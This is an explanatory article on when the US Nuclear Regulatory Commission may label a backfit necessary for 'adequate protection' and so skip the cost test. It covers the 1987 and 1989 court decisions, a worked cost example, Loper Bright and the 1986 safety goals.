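# Disputes over when the NRC may label a requirement "adequate protection"

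## What changes when a requirement is labelled adequate protection?

"Adequate protection" is the level of public safety that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the law governing civilian nuclear power in the United States, requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to ensure. The NRC is the federal agency that licenses and inspects nuclear plants, writes and enforces the rules for running them, and plans for accidents (NRC, 2026). Five commissioners lead the agency, and a permanent staff under an Executive Director for Operations does most of the work that plant owners encounter.

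The label matters most for plants that already hold a license. When the NRC wants to add a requirement to such a plant, it must ordinarily show that the extra safety justifies the expense. If the agency finds that the requirement is necessary for adequate protection, it doesn't have to show this, and the owner must comply whatever the cost. Neither Congress, the NRC nor any court has defined adequate protection numerically, so whether the NRC must justify the expense can depend on who may apply the label and on what grounds.

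### Two tiers in the statute

The phrase comes from section 182(a) of the Act, which requires the NRC to ensure that the use of nuclear material will "provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". In its rules and decisions, the agency often writes "no undue risk" instead, but both expressions refer to the same threshold.

Section 161, unlike section 182(a), grants powers without imposing a duty. Subsection (b) lets the NRC set whatever standards it considers "necessary or desirable" to protect health or to minimize danger to life or property. Subsection (i) lets it issue regulations and orders on the design, location and operation of nuclear facilities for the same purposes. "Desirable" and "minimize" go well beyond "adequate", so the agency can require more safety than section 182(a) does.

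The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, settled how the two provisions fit together in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), a case brought by an advocacy group. Judge Abner Mikva, writing for the court, read the Act as having two tiers. On the lower tier, the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on everyone who holds or seeks an operating license, without considering cost at either step. Adequate protection is not absolute protection, so a plant that meets the standard can still be made safer. The upper tier covers these further improvements. The NRC may choose whether to require them, and it may weigh their costs as strictly as it likes.

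The lower tier is thus a minimum that plants must meet regardless of cost. Most of the disputes that follow are about whether a measure belongs in that tier or the one above it, and the parties may well agree that the measure would make a plant safer.

### How the backfit rule works

A backfit is a new or changed NRC requirement imposed on a plant that has already been licensed. The regulation that governs backfits, 10 CFR 50.109, has had its present structure since 1988, when the NRC rewrote it after losing the case above. The eCFR's *Backfitting*, the government's online text of the rule, defines the term broadly to include changes to a plant's equipment and design and to the procedures and organization needed to run it. The change may result from a new regulation or from a new staff interpretation of an old one.

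According to the NRC staff's handbook, *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990), the backfit rule does not cover voluntary requests, most relaxations, requirements imposed by Congress, or purely administrative matters such as how many copies of a report an owner must file. Requests for information come under a separate rule that requires less justification.

For everything else, the starting point is the cost test in paragraph (a)(3), and a backfit must pass both of its parts. First, the NRC must determine that the backfit will bring a "substantial increase in the overall protection" of public health and safety or of national security. Second, it must determine that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs for that plant. A measure with a trivial benefit therefore fails even if it is cheap.

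The staff must support both findings with a written analysis. Paragraph (c) lists nine factors for this analysis, including the change in risk to the public from an accidental release, the radiation exposure of plant workers, the cost of installation and lost operating time, the added complexity of running the plant, and the burden on the NRC's resources. Complexity is listed because a new system can introduce new ways to fail.

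Paragraph (a)(4) then sets out three exceptions, and a backfit that fits any of them skips both the analysis and the cost test.

- The compliance exception, (a)(4)(i), applies when a change is necessary to bring a plant into line with its license, with existing rules or orders, or with the owner's written commitments.
- The necessity exception, (a)(4)(ii), applies when action is necessary to ensure that the plant provides adequate protection.
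- The redefinition exception, (a)(4)(iii), applies when the NRC is defining or redefining what level of protection counts as adequate.

The last two exceptions are easy to confuse. Suppose new river data show that a plant's flood wall is too low for the flood the NRC already expects plants to withstand. The plant falls short of the existing standard, so the necessity exception applies. If the NRC instead concludes that plants should withstand a rarer and larger flood than it previously required, it is changing the standard and would invoke the redefinition exception. In both cases, the owner builds a higher wall without anyone asking whether it is worth the money.

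An exception applies only if the Commission or its staff finds and declares that it fits, and backs the finding with a "documented evaluation". Under paragraph (a)(6), the evaluation must state the objectives of the change, the reasons for it and the basis for invoking the exception. This is much less work than the nine-factor analysis. If the NRC needs a plant to act at once, it may issue the requirement first and write the evaluation later.

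Paragraph (a)(5) makes the label binding on the NRC as well as on the owner. If the agency determines that a backfit is necessary for adequate protection, it "shall always require" the backfit. The NRC does not have to show that the backfit is worth its cost, but it also cannot decline to require it because the repair is too expensive.

A plant must provide adequate protection regardless of cost, but cost can influence how it does so. Under paragraph (a)(7), if there are two or more ways to reach an adequate level of protection, the owner may ordinarily choose among them, and will presumably choose the cheapest. If the NRC needs to prescribe one way, it may consider cost in making the choice, provided that the way it picks achieves adequate protection.

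The NRC is revising much of its rulebook under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025. One large package of proposals, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would set new thresholds for when the agency may demand design changes under two newer licensing schemes, Parts 52 and 53 of its regulations. Its list of major provisions does not include a change to 50.109.

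### Who decides, and how an owner can object

The power to declare an exception formally belongs to "the Commission or staff, as appropriate", but in practice the staff make most of the decisions about individual plants. The governing directive, the NRC's *Management of Backfitting, Forward Fitting, Issue Finality, and Information Requests* (2019), makes the Executive Director responsible for the whole process. The Executive Director delegates plant-specific cases to the directors of the main program offices, such as the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, and to the heads of the NRC's regions. The program offices also initiate requirements for many plants, but if such a requirement is a new regulation, the commissioners normally have the final vote.

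The directive also sets the order of the staff's questions. They first ask whether action is necessary for adequate protection and, if it is, whether the public faces an imminent threat. If action is not necessary for adequate protection, they ask whether the compliance exception applies. They turn to the cost test only if it does not. The 2020 draft revision of the NRC's *Backfitting Guidelines* puts three screening questions before these: whether the action is exempt from the rule, whether the rule covers the plant, and whether the action is a backfit at all. On paper, then, the staff decide whether a measure is necessary for adequate protection before anyone has to apply the cost test. This order is a sensible guard against letting cost influence the safety finding, although engineers may still know roughly what a measure would cost.

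Adequate protection is also now the only one of the rule's justifications that removes cost from the decision altogether. In 1990 Allison and colleagues wrote that cost played no part under any of the exceptions. The 2019 directive requires the staff to include some consideration of cost in every evaluation that relies on the compliance exception, but has no such requirement for adequate protection. It cites *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2015 Supreme Court decision, for the view that an agency should give cost at least some thought unless Congress has indicated otherwise.

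The main internal check on the NRC staff is the Committee to Review Generic Requirements, a panel of senior managers that the agency set up in 1981, partly to eliminate unnecessary burdens on plant owners. The NRC lists members from several program offices, the General Counsel's office and one of the regions. The committee checks whether a proposed backfit is properly justified and recommends that the Executive Director approve, revise or reject it, but it has no veto. A program office that disagrees with the committee can take the question to the Executive Director, to whom the committee's chairman also reports.

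The committee conducted only one complex review between June 2025 and May 2026, according to the *Annual Report on the Review Activities* (King, 2026). It reviewed the proposed thresholds for design changes under Part 52 and raised no objection. It handles routine reviews by email, and these concern matters that do not appear to involve backfitting.

Allison and colleagues explain that a plant owner who disagrees with the staff may claim that something the staff presented as routine is really a backfit. The owner may also accept that it is a backfit but argue that it does not meet the criteria for the exception the staff invoked. This second argument directly challenges an adequate-protection label, and if it succeeds, the staff must either find another exception or put the measure through the cost test. Where the staff have relied on the cost test, the owner may ask them to modify or withdraw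 the requirement.

The director of the responsible program office decides an appeal first, and the Executive Director can review the decision. The first level is not very independent, because the director may have approved the backfit being appealed. NRC surveys in 1989 and 1990 also found that owners worried the agency would regard them as uncooperative if they filed claims or appeals. In response, the staff proposed changes to how they graded plants' performance. That evidence is more than thirty years old, but the NRC still regulates owners after their appeals end.

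The appeal process has always served owners better than the public. The D.C. Circuit noted that the NRC's original 1986 procedures let owners object at every stage but never provided for public comment. The current directive allows the Executive Director to review a proposed plant-specific backfit at the request of the owner or "stakeholders". But someone who thinks the staff wrongly failed to require a measure has no proposed backfit to appeal.

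### One change under both labels

A worked example shows how much can depend on the label. Its dollar value for radiation dose comes from the NRC, and everything else, including the plant and the accident, is invented.

Suppose the staff want a plant to install a $10 million backup cooling system. The plant has 20 years left to run, and the system would lower its core damage frequency, the estimated yearly chance that the reactor's fuel is severely damaged, by 1 in 100,000. Assume for simplicity that every case of core damage would expose the surrounding population to a total dose of 2 million person-rem. A person-rem is a unit of collective dose, so 1,000 people who each receive one rem receive 1,000 person-rem in total.

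Over 20 years the system removes a 1-in-5,000 chance of the accident. The expected dose that it averts is therefore:

0.00001 per year × 20 years × 2,000,000 person-rem = 400 person-rem

To compare this with $10 million, the staff need a dollar value for a person-rem. The NRC uses $5,200, which it announced in the Federal Register (2022) as a replacement for the $2,000 it had used since 1995. Each figure is the value of a statistical life, the sum society is assumed to be willing to pay to prevent one death, multiplied by the estimated risk of harm from each person-rem. The earlier calculation valued a statistical life at $3 million, and the newer one values it at $9 million. At $5,200 each, the 400 person-rem are worth $2.08 million.

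On this term alone, the cooling system fails the cost test by a wide margin, even if the staff accept that the reduction in risk is "substantial". The NRC's reassessment gives the $5,200 figure in 2014 dollars, so an up-to-date value would be higher, but a person-rem would have to be worth $25,000 for the system to break even on dose. Since 1995 the NRC has also discounted future health benefits to their present worth, which reduces the $2.08 million to about $1.1 million at 7 percent a year, or about $1.5 million at 3 percent.

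A real analysis would count more than the public's dose. Since 1995 the dollar value of a person-rem has covered only health effects, so the staff must value damage to homes, farmland and businesses separately. They would also count the dose that plant workers avoid and the cost of cleaning up the site and buying replacement electricity while the reactor is shut down. Without discounting, these other losses would have to reach roughly $40 billion per accident to close the remaining gap of $7.9 million. The result could therefore depend on how the staff estimate the economic damage from an accident that has never happened at that plant, and an owner's consultants would probably estimate it differently.

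Now suppose the staff declare the same cooling system necessary for adequate protection. They must write a documented evaluation, which should still discuss the risk because the 2019 directive calls for risk information in every backfit decision. The evaluation need not mention the $10 million cost. The owner must install the system even if it costs $100 million, but may ordinarily choose a $6 million change to existing equipment instead if that would reach the same level of protection. If the requirement applied to 50 similar reactors, the label would determine whether the industry spends half a billion dollars.

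Both versions have the same equipment, accident and probabilities. They differ only in whether the NRC judges the plant to be safe enough already without the new system, and the arithmetic does not determine that judgment. The NRC has numerical targets for plant risk, known as the safety goals, but they are not the legal test of adequate protection.

### Two opposite charges

People complained that the NRC backfitted too much, or too little, before the present rule existed. The first version of the rule, from 1970, contained no cost test. In 1979 the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, a partial meltdown in Pennsylvania, criticized the rule for not requiring the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the head of the NRC's Regulatory Reform Task Force charged that the staff's backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and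 might in some cases have made plants less safe.

The adequate-protection label sharpens each complaint. The first is that the NRC uses the label to avoid cost-benefit review. If the staff want a measure that would fail the cost test, as the cooling system does when judged on dose alone, they can declare it necessary for adequate protection. Because the term has no fixed definition, they only have to explain the decision in writing. Plant owners have an obvious reason to make this complaint, since they pay for the required measures.

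The second charge, mostly from safety advocates, is that the NRC withholds the label to spare plant owners expense. Once the agency finds a measure necessary for adequate protection, it must impose it regardless of cost, and it may also have to admit that plants have been operating without adequate protection. It can avoid both by describing the measure as a worthwhile improvement beyond adequate protection. The measure then has to pass the cost test, and if it fails, the plant continues operating unchanged, with the NRC's assurance that it has always been adequately safe.

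## How did the redefinition exception arise, and why did the courts not require a definition?

The redefinition exception dates from 1988. A court had thrown out the previous backfit rule because it let the NRC consider cost when deciding how much protection was adequate, and the NRC added the exception to fix this. The Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), the advocacy group that won that case, argued that cost could still influence decisions as long as nobody had defined "adequate protection". In 1989 the same court upheld the new rule without requiring a definition.

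### The 1970 rule

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, issued the first backfit rule in 1970. Reactor technology was changing quickly, and the agency wanted a standard for deciding when an older plant had to adopt a new safety feature. Under the rule, it could order a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection" required for public health and safety. This standard did not apply to orders that brought a plant into line with its license or existing rules, and the D.C. Circuit later inferred that the agency always had to issue such orders.

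The complaints that the NRC backfitted too much and that it backfitted too little could both be true, because the agency hardly used the rule. In its 1985 notice, which Allison and colleagues reprint, the NRC admitted that it had rarely invoked the rule formally and could not easily tell how far the standard had affected earlier decisions. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found disagreement even about what counted as a backfit. It concluded that owners should have to comply with a new requirement only if a designated official had imposed it after a documented analysis showed that it would substantially increase protection.

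### The cost test arrives in 1985

The NRC began rewriting the rule in 1983. It received 57 comments on its final proposal, 30 of them from utilities. UCS argued that the Atomic Energy Act did not let the agency consider cost when setting minimum safety standards. The Department of Energy argued that the NRC could not use cost to decide whether a plant met the adequate-protection test, but had broad discretion to weigh it for other purposes. The court adopted a similar position two years later.

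The commissioners adopted the new rule in September 1985 by three votes to two. It kept the idea of a substantial increase in protection and also required that the increase justify the cost. It made exceptions for compliance and for immediate action to prevent "undue risk". A footnote extended similar treatment to less urgent action for the same purpose.

In its statement explaining the rule, the NRC wrote that these exceptions did not include "new or modified interpretations of what constitutes no undue risk". The cost test would therefore apply to such interpretations, even though the provisions, read alone, seem to exempt everything necessary for adequate protection.

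In the flood-wall example, the owner would still have had to meet the existing minimum standard whatever the cost, but the NRC could not have required protection against a larger flood without first showing that higher walls were worth the money.

Commissioner James Asselstine, one of the two dissenters, singled out the same sentence because, taken literally, it also applied to new interpretations that relaxed a standard. To weaken emergency planning, the NRC would have to find that doing so substantially increased safety. He predicted that such ambiguities would lead to litigation. They did, although the court objected to a different consequence of the sentence.

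Asselstine's larger complaint was that the cost test was tilted against new requirements. The Commission had recently rejected improvements that would have halved the risk to the public from the Indian Point plant near New York City, he wrote, because it did not consider that reduction "substantial". The rule's nine factors also included the cost of replacement electricity while a plant shut down to install a backfit, but omitted what preventing an accident would save in replacement electricity and in damage to the plant and surrounding property. The NRC staff now count such losses, as in the cooling-system example, so this part of his complaint is much weaker today.

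His complaint about risk estimates looks more justified today. For several years the staff had wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to upgrade its emergency feedwater system, which supplies cooling water when the normal supply fails. The owner and the staff each studied the system's reliability, and their estimates differed by a factor of 100. While they argued, the plant kept running without a substantial upgrade. In June 1985 it lost all feedwater after 14 separate pieces of equipment failed. Neither study had included a control system that apparently contributed to the loss. If the 1985 rule had survived, the NRC would have needed estimates of this kind even to raise the minimum level of safety.

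Chairman Nunzio Palladino, who voted for the rule, replied that it required only an analysis and an explicit judgment. He added that the staff could consider any relevant information, including their own expertise, and that the exceptions covered urgent risks. He gave a reasonable defense of the cost test for optional improvements but did not explain why the test should apply to a new judgment about the minimum the public needed.

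### Why the court vacated the rule

UCS asked the D.C. Circuit to hold that the NRC could never consider cost in backfitting. The NRC said in a footnote to its brief that it ignored cost when applying the "no undue risk" standard, but would weigh costs and benefits before adopting a stricter one. The court rejected both positions in August 1987. Under its two-tier reading, the NRC could not consider cost in setting the level of adequate protection, but could consider it when requiring more protection than that.

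Judge Mikva conceded that the word "adequate" gave the NRC some discretion and that the text alone did not settle the matter. He gave weight to the omission of costs from section 182(a), which mentioned only health and safety, even though Congress had been telling agencies to compare costs and benefits since the Flood Control Act of 1936. In 1974 an industry witness urged Congress to require a showing that added safety was worth the money and delay. Representative Chet Holifield answered that this would undoubtedly involve changes to the Atomic Energy Act.

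The precedents gave the court only limited support. In *Power Reactor Development Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court had said that the agency could not consider money already spent on building a plant when deciding whether it was safe to operate. Mikva acknowledged that this was narrower than a ban on considering any cost. The NRC's general counsel had argued in 1979 that the decision left open whether the agency could consider other costs.

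The Atomic Energy Commission's decision in *Maine Yankee* (1973) was more directly relevant. Opponents of a plant had asked the agency to weigh the plant's risks against its benefits. The agency refused, reasoning that a plant "is no safer because it is needed" and no more dangerous because the public could do without it. The court adopted this reading.

The court then applied the ban on considering cost to both steps of the NRC's work. Mikva wrote that adequate protection "is not a self-defining concept", so the NRC had to decide what it included before checking whether a plant provided it. The court was right to treat the steps alike, because if the NRC could set a low standard on the grounds that a high one was expensive, it would seldom need to excuse a plant from meeting it.

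The court could have read the 1985 rule as lawful if not for the NRC's own explanation of it. The court called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness", said it suspected the NRC had written it that way on purpose, and vacated both the rule and the manual chapter that implemented it. It told the NRC to write a replacement that explicitly followed the two tiers. It did not decide whether the NRC had wrongly left the savings from avoided accidents out of its analysis, or whether the rule relied too heavily on estimates of accident probability.

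### Judge Williams's objection

Judge Stephen Williams agreed that the NRC could require more than adequate protection and consider cost when doing so, and that it had to clarify its rule. He refused to join the part of the opinion that barred the NRC from considering cost in the lower tier. In his view, neither side had disputed that point, so the court's discussion was dictum, a remark that is not needed to decide the case and does not bind later courts.

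Williams also thought the ban might be dangerous. He imagined a safety measure that would save a modest number of lives at great expense, at a time when other sources of energy were scarce and losing nuclear power would cause economic shocks worse than those of the 1970s. More people might die from the shortage than the measure would save. He thought such costs should affect what level of protection counted as adequate. He warned that the majority's reading could make the Act a "suicide pact", though he considered the scenario remote.

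The harm in his example is ultimately loss of life, so a regulator could accept his argument and still ignore what new equipment would cost a plant's owner. But the majority did not allow for this distinction. It had adopted *Maine Yankee*, under which the need for a plant's electricity has no bearing on whether the plant is safe enough. In a real electricity shortage, Congress would have to provide the remedy.

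Another of his examples, which supports the two-tier reading against UCS, is a safety device that is cheap to build into a new reactor but very expensive to add to an old one. If the NRC could never consider cost, it would have to require the device in every plant, perhaps forcing old ones to close, or in none. With two tiers, it can require the device only in new plants, provided the old ones are adequately safe without it.

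When the D.C. Circuit returned to the subject in 1989, it described the ban as its ground for vacating the 1985 rule. It did not adopt Williams's view that the ban was dictum.

### An unmet standard or a changed one

The NRC did not appeal. It said the court's view of cost matched its own, and it proposed a new rule five weeks after the decision. The final version, which Allison and colleagues also reprint, appeared in June 1988. It added the redefinition exception and the provision that the NRC must always require a backfit necessary for adequate protection. It also dropped "immediately" from what is now the necessity exception, so it no longer depended on urgency.

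The NRC explained that it could redefine adequate protection without writing a general definition. It would be redefining the term whenever it judged that plants following the rules had the level of protection previously considered adequate, but that this level was no longer enough. The necessity exception applies instead when a plant follows the rules but still falls short of the level they were meant to provide.

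The industry disliked both exceptions. The Nuclear Utility Backfitting and Reform Group (NUBARG), an association of power companies, wanted to delete the necessity exception as redundant because it said it had found no case in which the NRC had demanded more than compliance to keep a plant at the existing level of protection. Two other commenters wanted to delete the redefinition exception. Many commenters wanted the NRC to use whichever exception remained only when significant new information or an event clearly showed that action was needed.

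The NRC kept both exceptions. It cited a 1986 staff paper as evidence that compliance had sometimes proved insufficient. It said that without the redefinition exception, the rule might imply that the agency could not raise the standard, or could do so only after considering cost. It also refused to make redefinition depend on new information, although it expected to redefine adequate protection only rarely.

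The two exceptions are easy to tell apart when the existing standard is precise. If a rule requires plants to withstand any earthquake expected at least once in 10,000 years, and new evidence shows that one plant was built to withstand only weaker earthquakes, the necessity exception applies because the plant falls short of an unchanged standard.

But suppose the rule requires plants to withstand the worst earthquake in the historical record, with some margin for gaps in the data. The NRC's general design criteria use wording of this kind. The plant may still comply after the new evidence arrives. The NRC must then decide what level of protection the rule was meant to secure, which nobody wrote down. It could conclude either that the rule was always meant to protect to roughly the 10,000-year level and the plant falls short, or that the plant provides the intended protection and the NRC now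 wants more. The evidence and the construction work would be the same in either case.

New facts can also change opinions about how much risk is acceptable. An accident may show both that a failure is more likely than engineers had believed and that its consequences are worse than the public will tolerate. An order responding to the accident could then both restore the old level of protection and raise it. The NRC's 2012 orders after the Fukushima accident raised this problem again.

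The choice of exception makes little financial difference to the owner, because both avoid the cost test, but it matters more for what the NRC must show and admit. To use the necessity exception, the agency needs grounds for believing that a plant in compliance is not safe enough, so it must acknowledge that the plant has fallen below the legal minimum. Under the redefinition exception, it can say that the plant was adequately protected until the standard changed. The agency might prefer this explanation if it is anxious to avoid alarming people who live near the plant.

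### The presumption that compliance is enough

When the NRC writes a safety rule, it identifies a hazard and requires plants to handle it with a margin for error and reliable backup systems. The agency presumes that a plant that follows these rules provides adequate protection. Evidence can overcome this presumption by showing that the NRC did not foresee a hazard, that a known hazard is much more likely than the agency had thought, or that the margins and backups are too weak.

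According to the NRC, this presumption makes a definition of adequate protection less important than UCS believed. The staff can usually start by asking whether a plant complies, and often they need to ask nothing else. In the first year after the 1985 rule took effect, most backfits at individual plants were compliance backfits. This is less reassuring than the NRC suggested, because the staff chose the classification and had a reason to use the compliance exception whenever they could, since it spared them the nine-factor analysis.

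One citizens' group argued that if safety rules define adequate protection, the NRC cannot apply the cost test when writing them, because cost would then help set the minimum. The NRC answered that its rules do not define adequate protection. It said that some of them require more than the minimum, and that it may consider cost for those.

The answer is consistent with the 1987 decision, but it means nobody can work out the minimum by reading the rulebook. A plant might break a rule that goes beyond adequate protection and still be adequately safe, or follow every rule and be unsafe because of a hazard the NRC had missed. To find the minimum, an outsider would at least have to know which rules went beyond adequate protection, and the NRC did not identify them in its notice.

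### The NRC's case for judgment

UCS feared that the NRC would set adequate protection so low that almost every proposed improvement would face the cost test, while the industry feared a level so high that almost none would. Both wanted to know what the term meant, and UCS asked for the criteria for deciding whether a measure was needed for adequate protection or went beyond it. Another commenter asked for "some real numbers" on radioactive releases and the consequences of accidents.

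The NRC replied that Congress had neither defined the term nor told the agency to define it. It argued that a definition would have to be verbal or numerical. A verbal definition might be that adequate protection means "no undue risk" rather than zero risk. This would be accurate, but it would not help the staff decide a difficult case or stop them from abusing the term. A numerical definition would need better risk estimates than engineers could produce in 1988, although the NRC thought its work on the safety goals might eventually lead to one.

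The NRC considered risk estimates too weak to mark the boundary of adequate protection, yet its cost test depended on the same kind of estimate for everything beyond that boundary. The agency could reasonably answer that the test treats an estimate as one consideration among several. An error in the estimate therefore does less harm than it would if the estimate automatically decided whether an owner had to spend money. Allison and colleagues note that the NRC sometimes bases backfit decisions on qualitative factors.

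The NRC offered expert judgment in place of a definition. It would exercise that judgment through general rules where possible and through individual decisions where the rules were insufficient. It compared the second method to common law, in which judges decide one case at a time and earlier decisions guide later ones. Senior officials would be responsible for the decisions, and the documented evaluations would record the reasons and, over time, form a consistent body of precedent. The NRC also reminded UCS of its own comment on the proposed 1985 rule that safety standards ultimately came down to "the reasoned professional judgment of the responsible official."

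The comparison with common law is weaker than it looks because a court explains its decision whichever side wins. The backfit rule requires a documented evaluation when the NRC uses an exception, but does not require one when the staff decide that a measure is not necessary for adequate protection. The resulting precedents would mostly show why the NRC had applied the label, while UCS was worried about the cases in which the NRC did not apply it.

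UCS gave three examples of what it considered abuse:

- It said that the backfit rule had stopped the NRC from requiring two plants to inspect and analyze pump shafts that might crack. The NRC replied that it had asked for information under a separate provision, and that the plants were already doing the analyses when it wrote to them.
- It said that concern about cost had blocked improvements to the Mark I containment, a reactor enclosure that might fail in some severe accidents. The NRC replied that the overall risk at these plants was not undue, so it could lawfully consider cost.
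- It said that plants designed by Babcock & Wilcox posed undue risks. An NRC director had rejected a petition about them in October 1987, finding no substantial safety issue that justified suspending a license.

The NRC answered the pump shaft example well by correcting a factual error. It said the other two examples showed only that UCS disagreed with its conclusions, not that the NRC had misused the standard. That is a fair point about proof, but it also supports UCS's argument. If engineers decide that a plant is safe enough partly because the repair is expensive, their written conclusion may look exactly like an honest safety judgment, and without criteria an outsider has little to compare it with.

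As a middle course between a vague phrase and a number, the NRC could also have listed the considerations that count toward adequate protection and those that do not, such as the price of a repair. It came close to doing this in its own notice, where it discussed unforeseen hazards, safety margins and backup systems. Such a list would not have decided difficult cases, but the staff would have had to explain a refusal in terms that critics and courts could check.

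### Why the 1989 court accepted an undefined term

UCS took these arguments back to court and lost. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*, decided on July 25, 1989, the D.C. Circuit held that the 1988 rule was valid on its face because the NRC had cleared up the ambiguities of the earlier version. Judge Mikva, who had written the severe 1987 opinion, also wrote this one.

UCS argued that without "objective criteria" the NRC could let cost influence its decisions while claiming to consider only safety. The court answered that because Congress had given no specific guidance on what adequate protection required, the NRC should have discretion to decide case by case, using its technical expertise and all the relevant information. The ruling was orthodox administrative law. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), the Supreme Court had generally let agencies choose between making general rules and developing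 a standard through individual decisions.

The two opinions conflict less than their tone suggests. In 1987 the court objected that the NRC had been vague about whether cost could affect the minimum level of protection. The Act settles that question, so the rule had to be clear about it. But the Act does not specify how much protection is adequate, and in the later opinion the court was unwilling to make the NRC supply a definition that Congress had left out.

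I find the court's reasoning persuasive as a reading of the statute, but it does not remove the danger that UCS described.

 A rule that states that cost is irrelevant cannot show whether an official privately considered it.

Because the court upheld the rule only on its face, opponents can still challenge particular uses of it. They might produce a memo showing that the staff first rejected a measure as too expensive and then described the plant as adequately protected. A plant owner might show that the NRC had invoked an exception without a reasoned basis. The owner's task is easier because it has an order to challenge and a documented evaluation to criticize, while someone living near a plant where the NRC has done nothing may have neither. The Supreme Court also held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to take enforcement action.

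### Judicial review after *Loper Bright*

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* (1984), which had required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means.

This does little to weaken the two-tier reading. The D.C. Circuit declined to defer to the NRC in 1987 because it saw the role of cost as a pure question of statutory interpretation, and it added that the answer was clear enough to make *Chevron* irrelevant. Williams criticized the majority for "unceremoniously dumping" deference, but on this point the majority was closer to the position the Supreme Court later adopted. *Loper Bright* also left earlier decisions that had relied on *Chevron* standing as precedents.

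The change matters more if the NRC adopts a new reading of the Act. Williams noted in 1987 that the agency had not made clear whether it thought the law required it to ignore cost or had chosen that reading from several lawful ones. Under *Loper Bright*, a court would look for the single best reading. If the NRC now decided that a national energy shortage could affect what was adequate, it could not win just by showing that its view was reasonable.

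Decisions about particular plants are different, because the case-by-case discretion that the court accepted in 1989 probably survives *Loper Bright*. The Supreme Court recognized in that case that Congress sometimes gives an agency discretion, including through flexible words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable". A court must then determine the limits of that discretion and check that the agency has reasoned properly within them. "Adequate" is a similar word, and section 182(a) refers to what the Commission needs in order "to find" that protection is adequate. Whether a flood wall is high enough is also largely a technical question, and courts still give agencies considerable latitude on such questions.

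Its outer limits are less settled. An owner could argue that protection against an extraordinarily remote hazard goes beyond anything "adequate" can mean, so the measure must pass the cost test. A court would have to decide for itself whether the Act set such a limit, though it could reject an extreme requirement without saying exactly where the limit lay.

An owner may also be able to sue in its home circuit, where the D.C. Circuit's decisions are persuasive but not binding. It could cite *Michigan v. Environmental Protection Agency*, in which the Supreme Court held that the word "appropriate" required an agency to consider cost. The 1987 court had drawn the opposite conclusion from Congress's silence about cost in section 182(a). The 1987 reading still seems better, because section 182(a) ties "adequate" to public health and safety, and the agency had read it that way since at least 1973.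 But another court would have to reach that conclusion itself, and the NRC's agreement would not settle the matter.

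## Could a number mark where adequate protection ends?

When the NRC declined in 1988 to define adequate protection, it said its work on the safety goals might eventually lead to a numerical definition. The agency now uses numbers for reactor risk in much of its work, but it has never made any of them the legal minimum. It came closest while drafting Part 53, its new licensing rules for reactors, when the staff proposed binding risk limits and the commissioners took them out. A number would make the boundary easier to see, but it would also shift much of the argument to the risk estimates.

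### The 1986 safety goals

The commissioners adopted the safety goals in August 1986 in a policy statement, which does not bind plant owners as a regulation does. The statement begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that a plant should not add significantly to the risks to life and health of people living nearby. The second is that nuclear power should be about as safe for society as competing ways of generating electricity, or safer, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

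The commissioners then defined "significantly" numerically. Under their two "quantitative health objectives", a plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to risks that people already face.

The prompt-death objective covers people within a mile of the plant, who might die soon after a severe accident from a very large dose of radiation. The NRC took an average American's chance of dying in an accident of any other kind as about 5 in 10,000 a year, which gives:

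0.0005 per year × 0.001 = 0.0000005 per year, or 5 in 10 million

The cancer objective covers people within ten miles. Cancer from all other causes kills about 2 in 1,000 Americans a year, so the limit is:

0.002 per year × 0.001 = 0.000002 per year, or 2 in a million

An appendix to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) derives both figures, but one input, the risk of accidental death, has since risen. Accidents killed more than 220,000 Americans in 2023, many of them by drug overdose, which puts the risk nearer to 7 in 10,000. The same formula would now let a plant impose a risk of about 7 in 10 million, although reactors have not become any safer or more useful. The NRC still uses the older figure. The 0.1 percent is also a policy choice, and the Atomic Energy Act gives no basis for choosing it over 1 percent or 0.01 percent.

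To calculate anyone's risk of death, analysts must follow an accident from the first equipment failure through the release of radioactive material, the weather and the evacuation. The NRC therefore uses two benchmarks that measure earlier stages of an accident. A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year stands in for the cancer objective, and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year for the prompt-death objective. A large early release escapes the plant before people nearby have had time to leave.

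The benchmarks work only if an accident would kill a small enough share of the people exposed to it:

0.00001 large early releases per year × 5 percent chance of prompt death = 5 in 10 million

0.0001 core damage accidents per year × 2 percent chance of fatal cancer = 2 in a million

A 2007 NRC study of possible licensing frameworks used chances of about 3 percent and 0.4 percent. With those figures, a plant that met the benchmarks would meet the objectives with some margin. The figures came from studies of large water-cooled reactors. The NRC accepts that "core damage" may have no useful meaning in a molten salt reactor, where the fuel may already be liquid.

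### Why the goals are not the legal line

The NRC has long held that the goals are a guide to how well its regulations work as a whole, while adequate protection is a finding about a particular plant. In the 1990s, owners estimated their plants' risks at the agency's request, and some estimates exceeded the core damage benchmark. The NRC did not conclude from this that those plants lacked adequate protection.

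The two standards also have different purposes. Adequate protection is the legal minimum, and a plant that falls short of it cannot lawfully operate as it is. The safety goals mark the level of safety beyond which the NRC will find it hard to justify asking for more. The cost test applies to plants between the two, which are lawful but could reasonably be safer. If the NRC made the goals the legal minimum, it would have to impose every measure needed to reach them, whatever the cost.

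One of the 1986 goals also raises a legal difficulty because it compares nuclear power with other ways of making electricity. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit read the Act to mean that the public's need for a plant has no bearing on whether the plant is safe enough. An opponent could argue that the dangers of coal have no bearing on it either.

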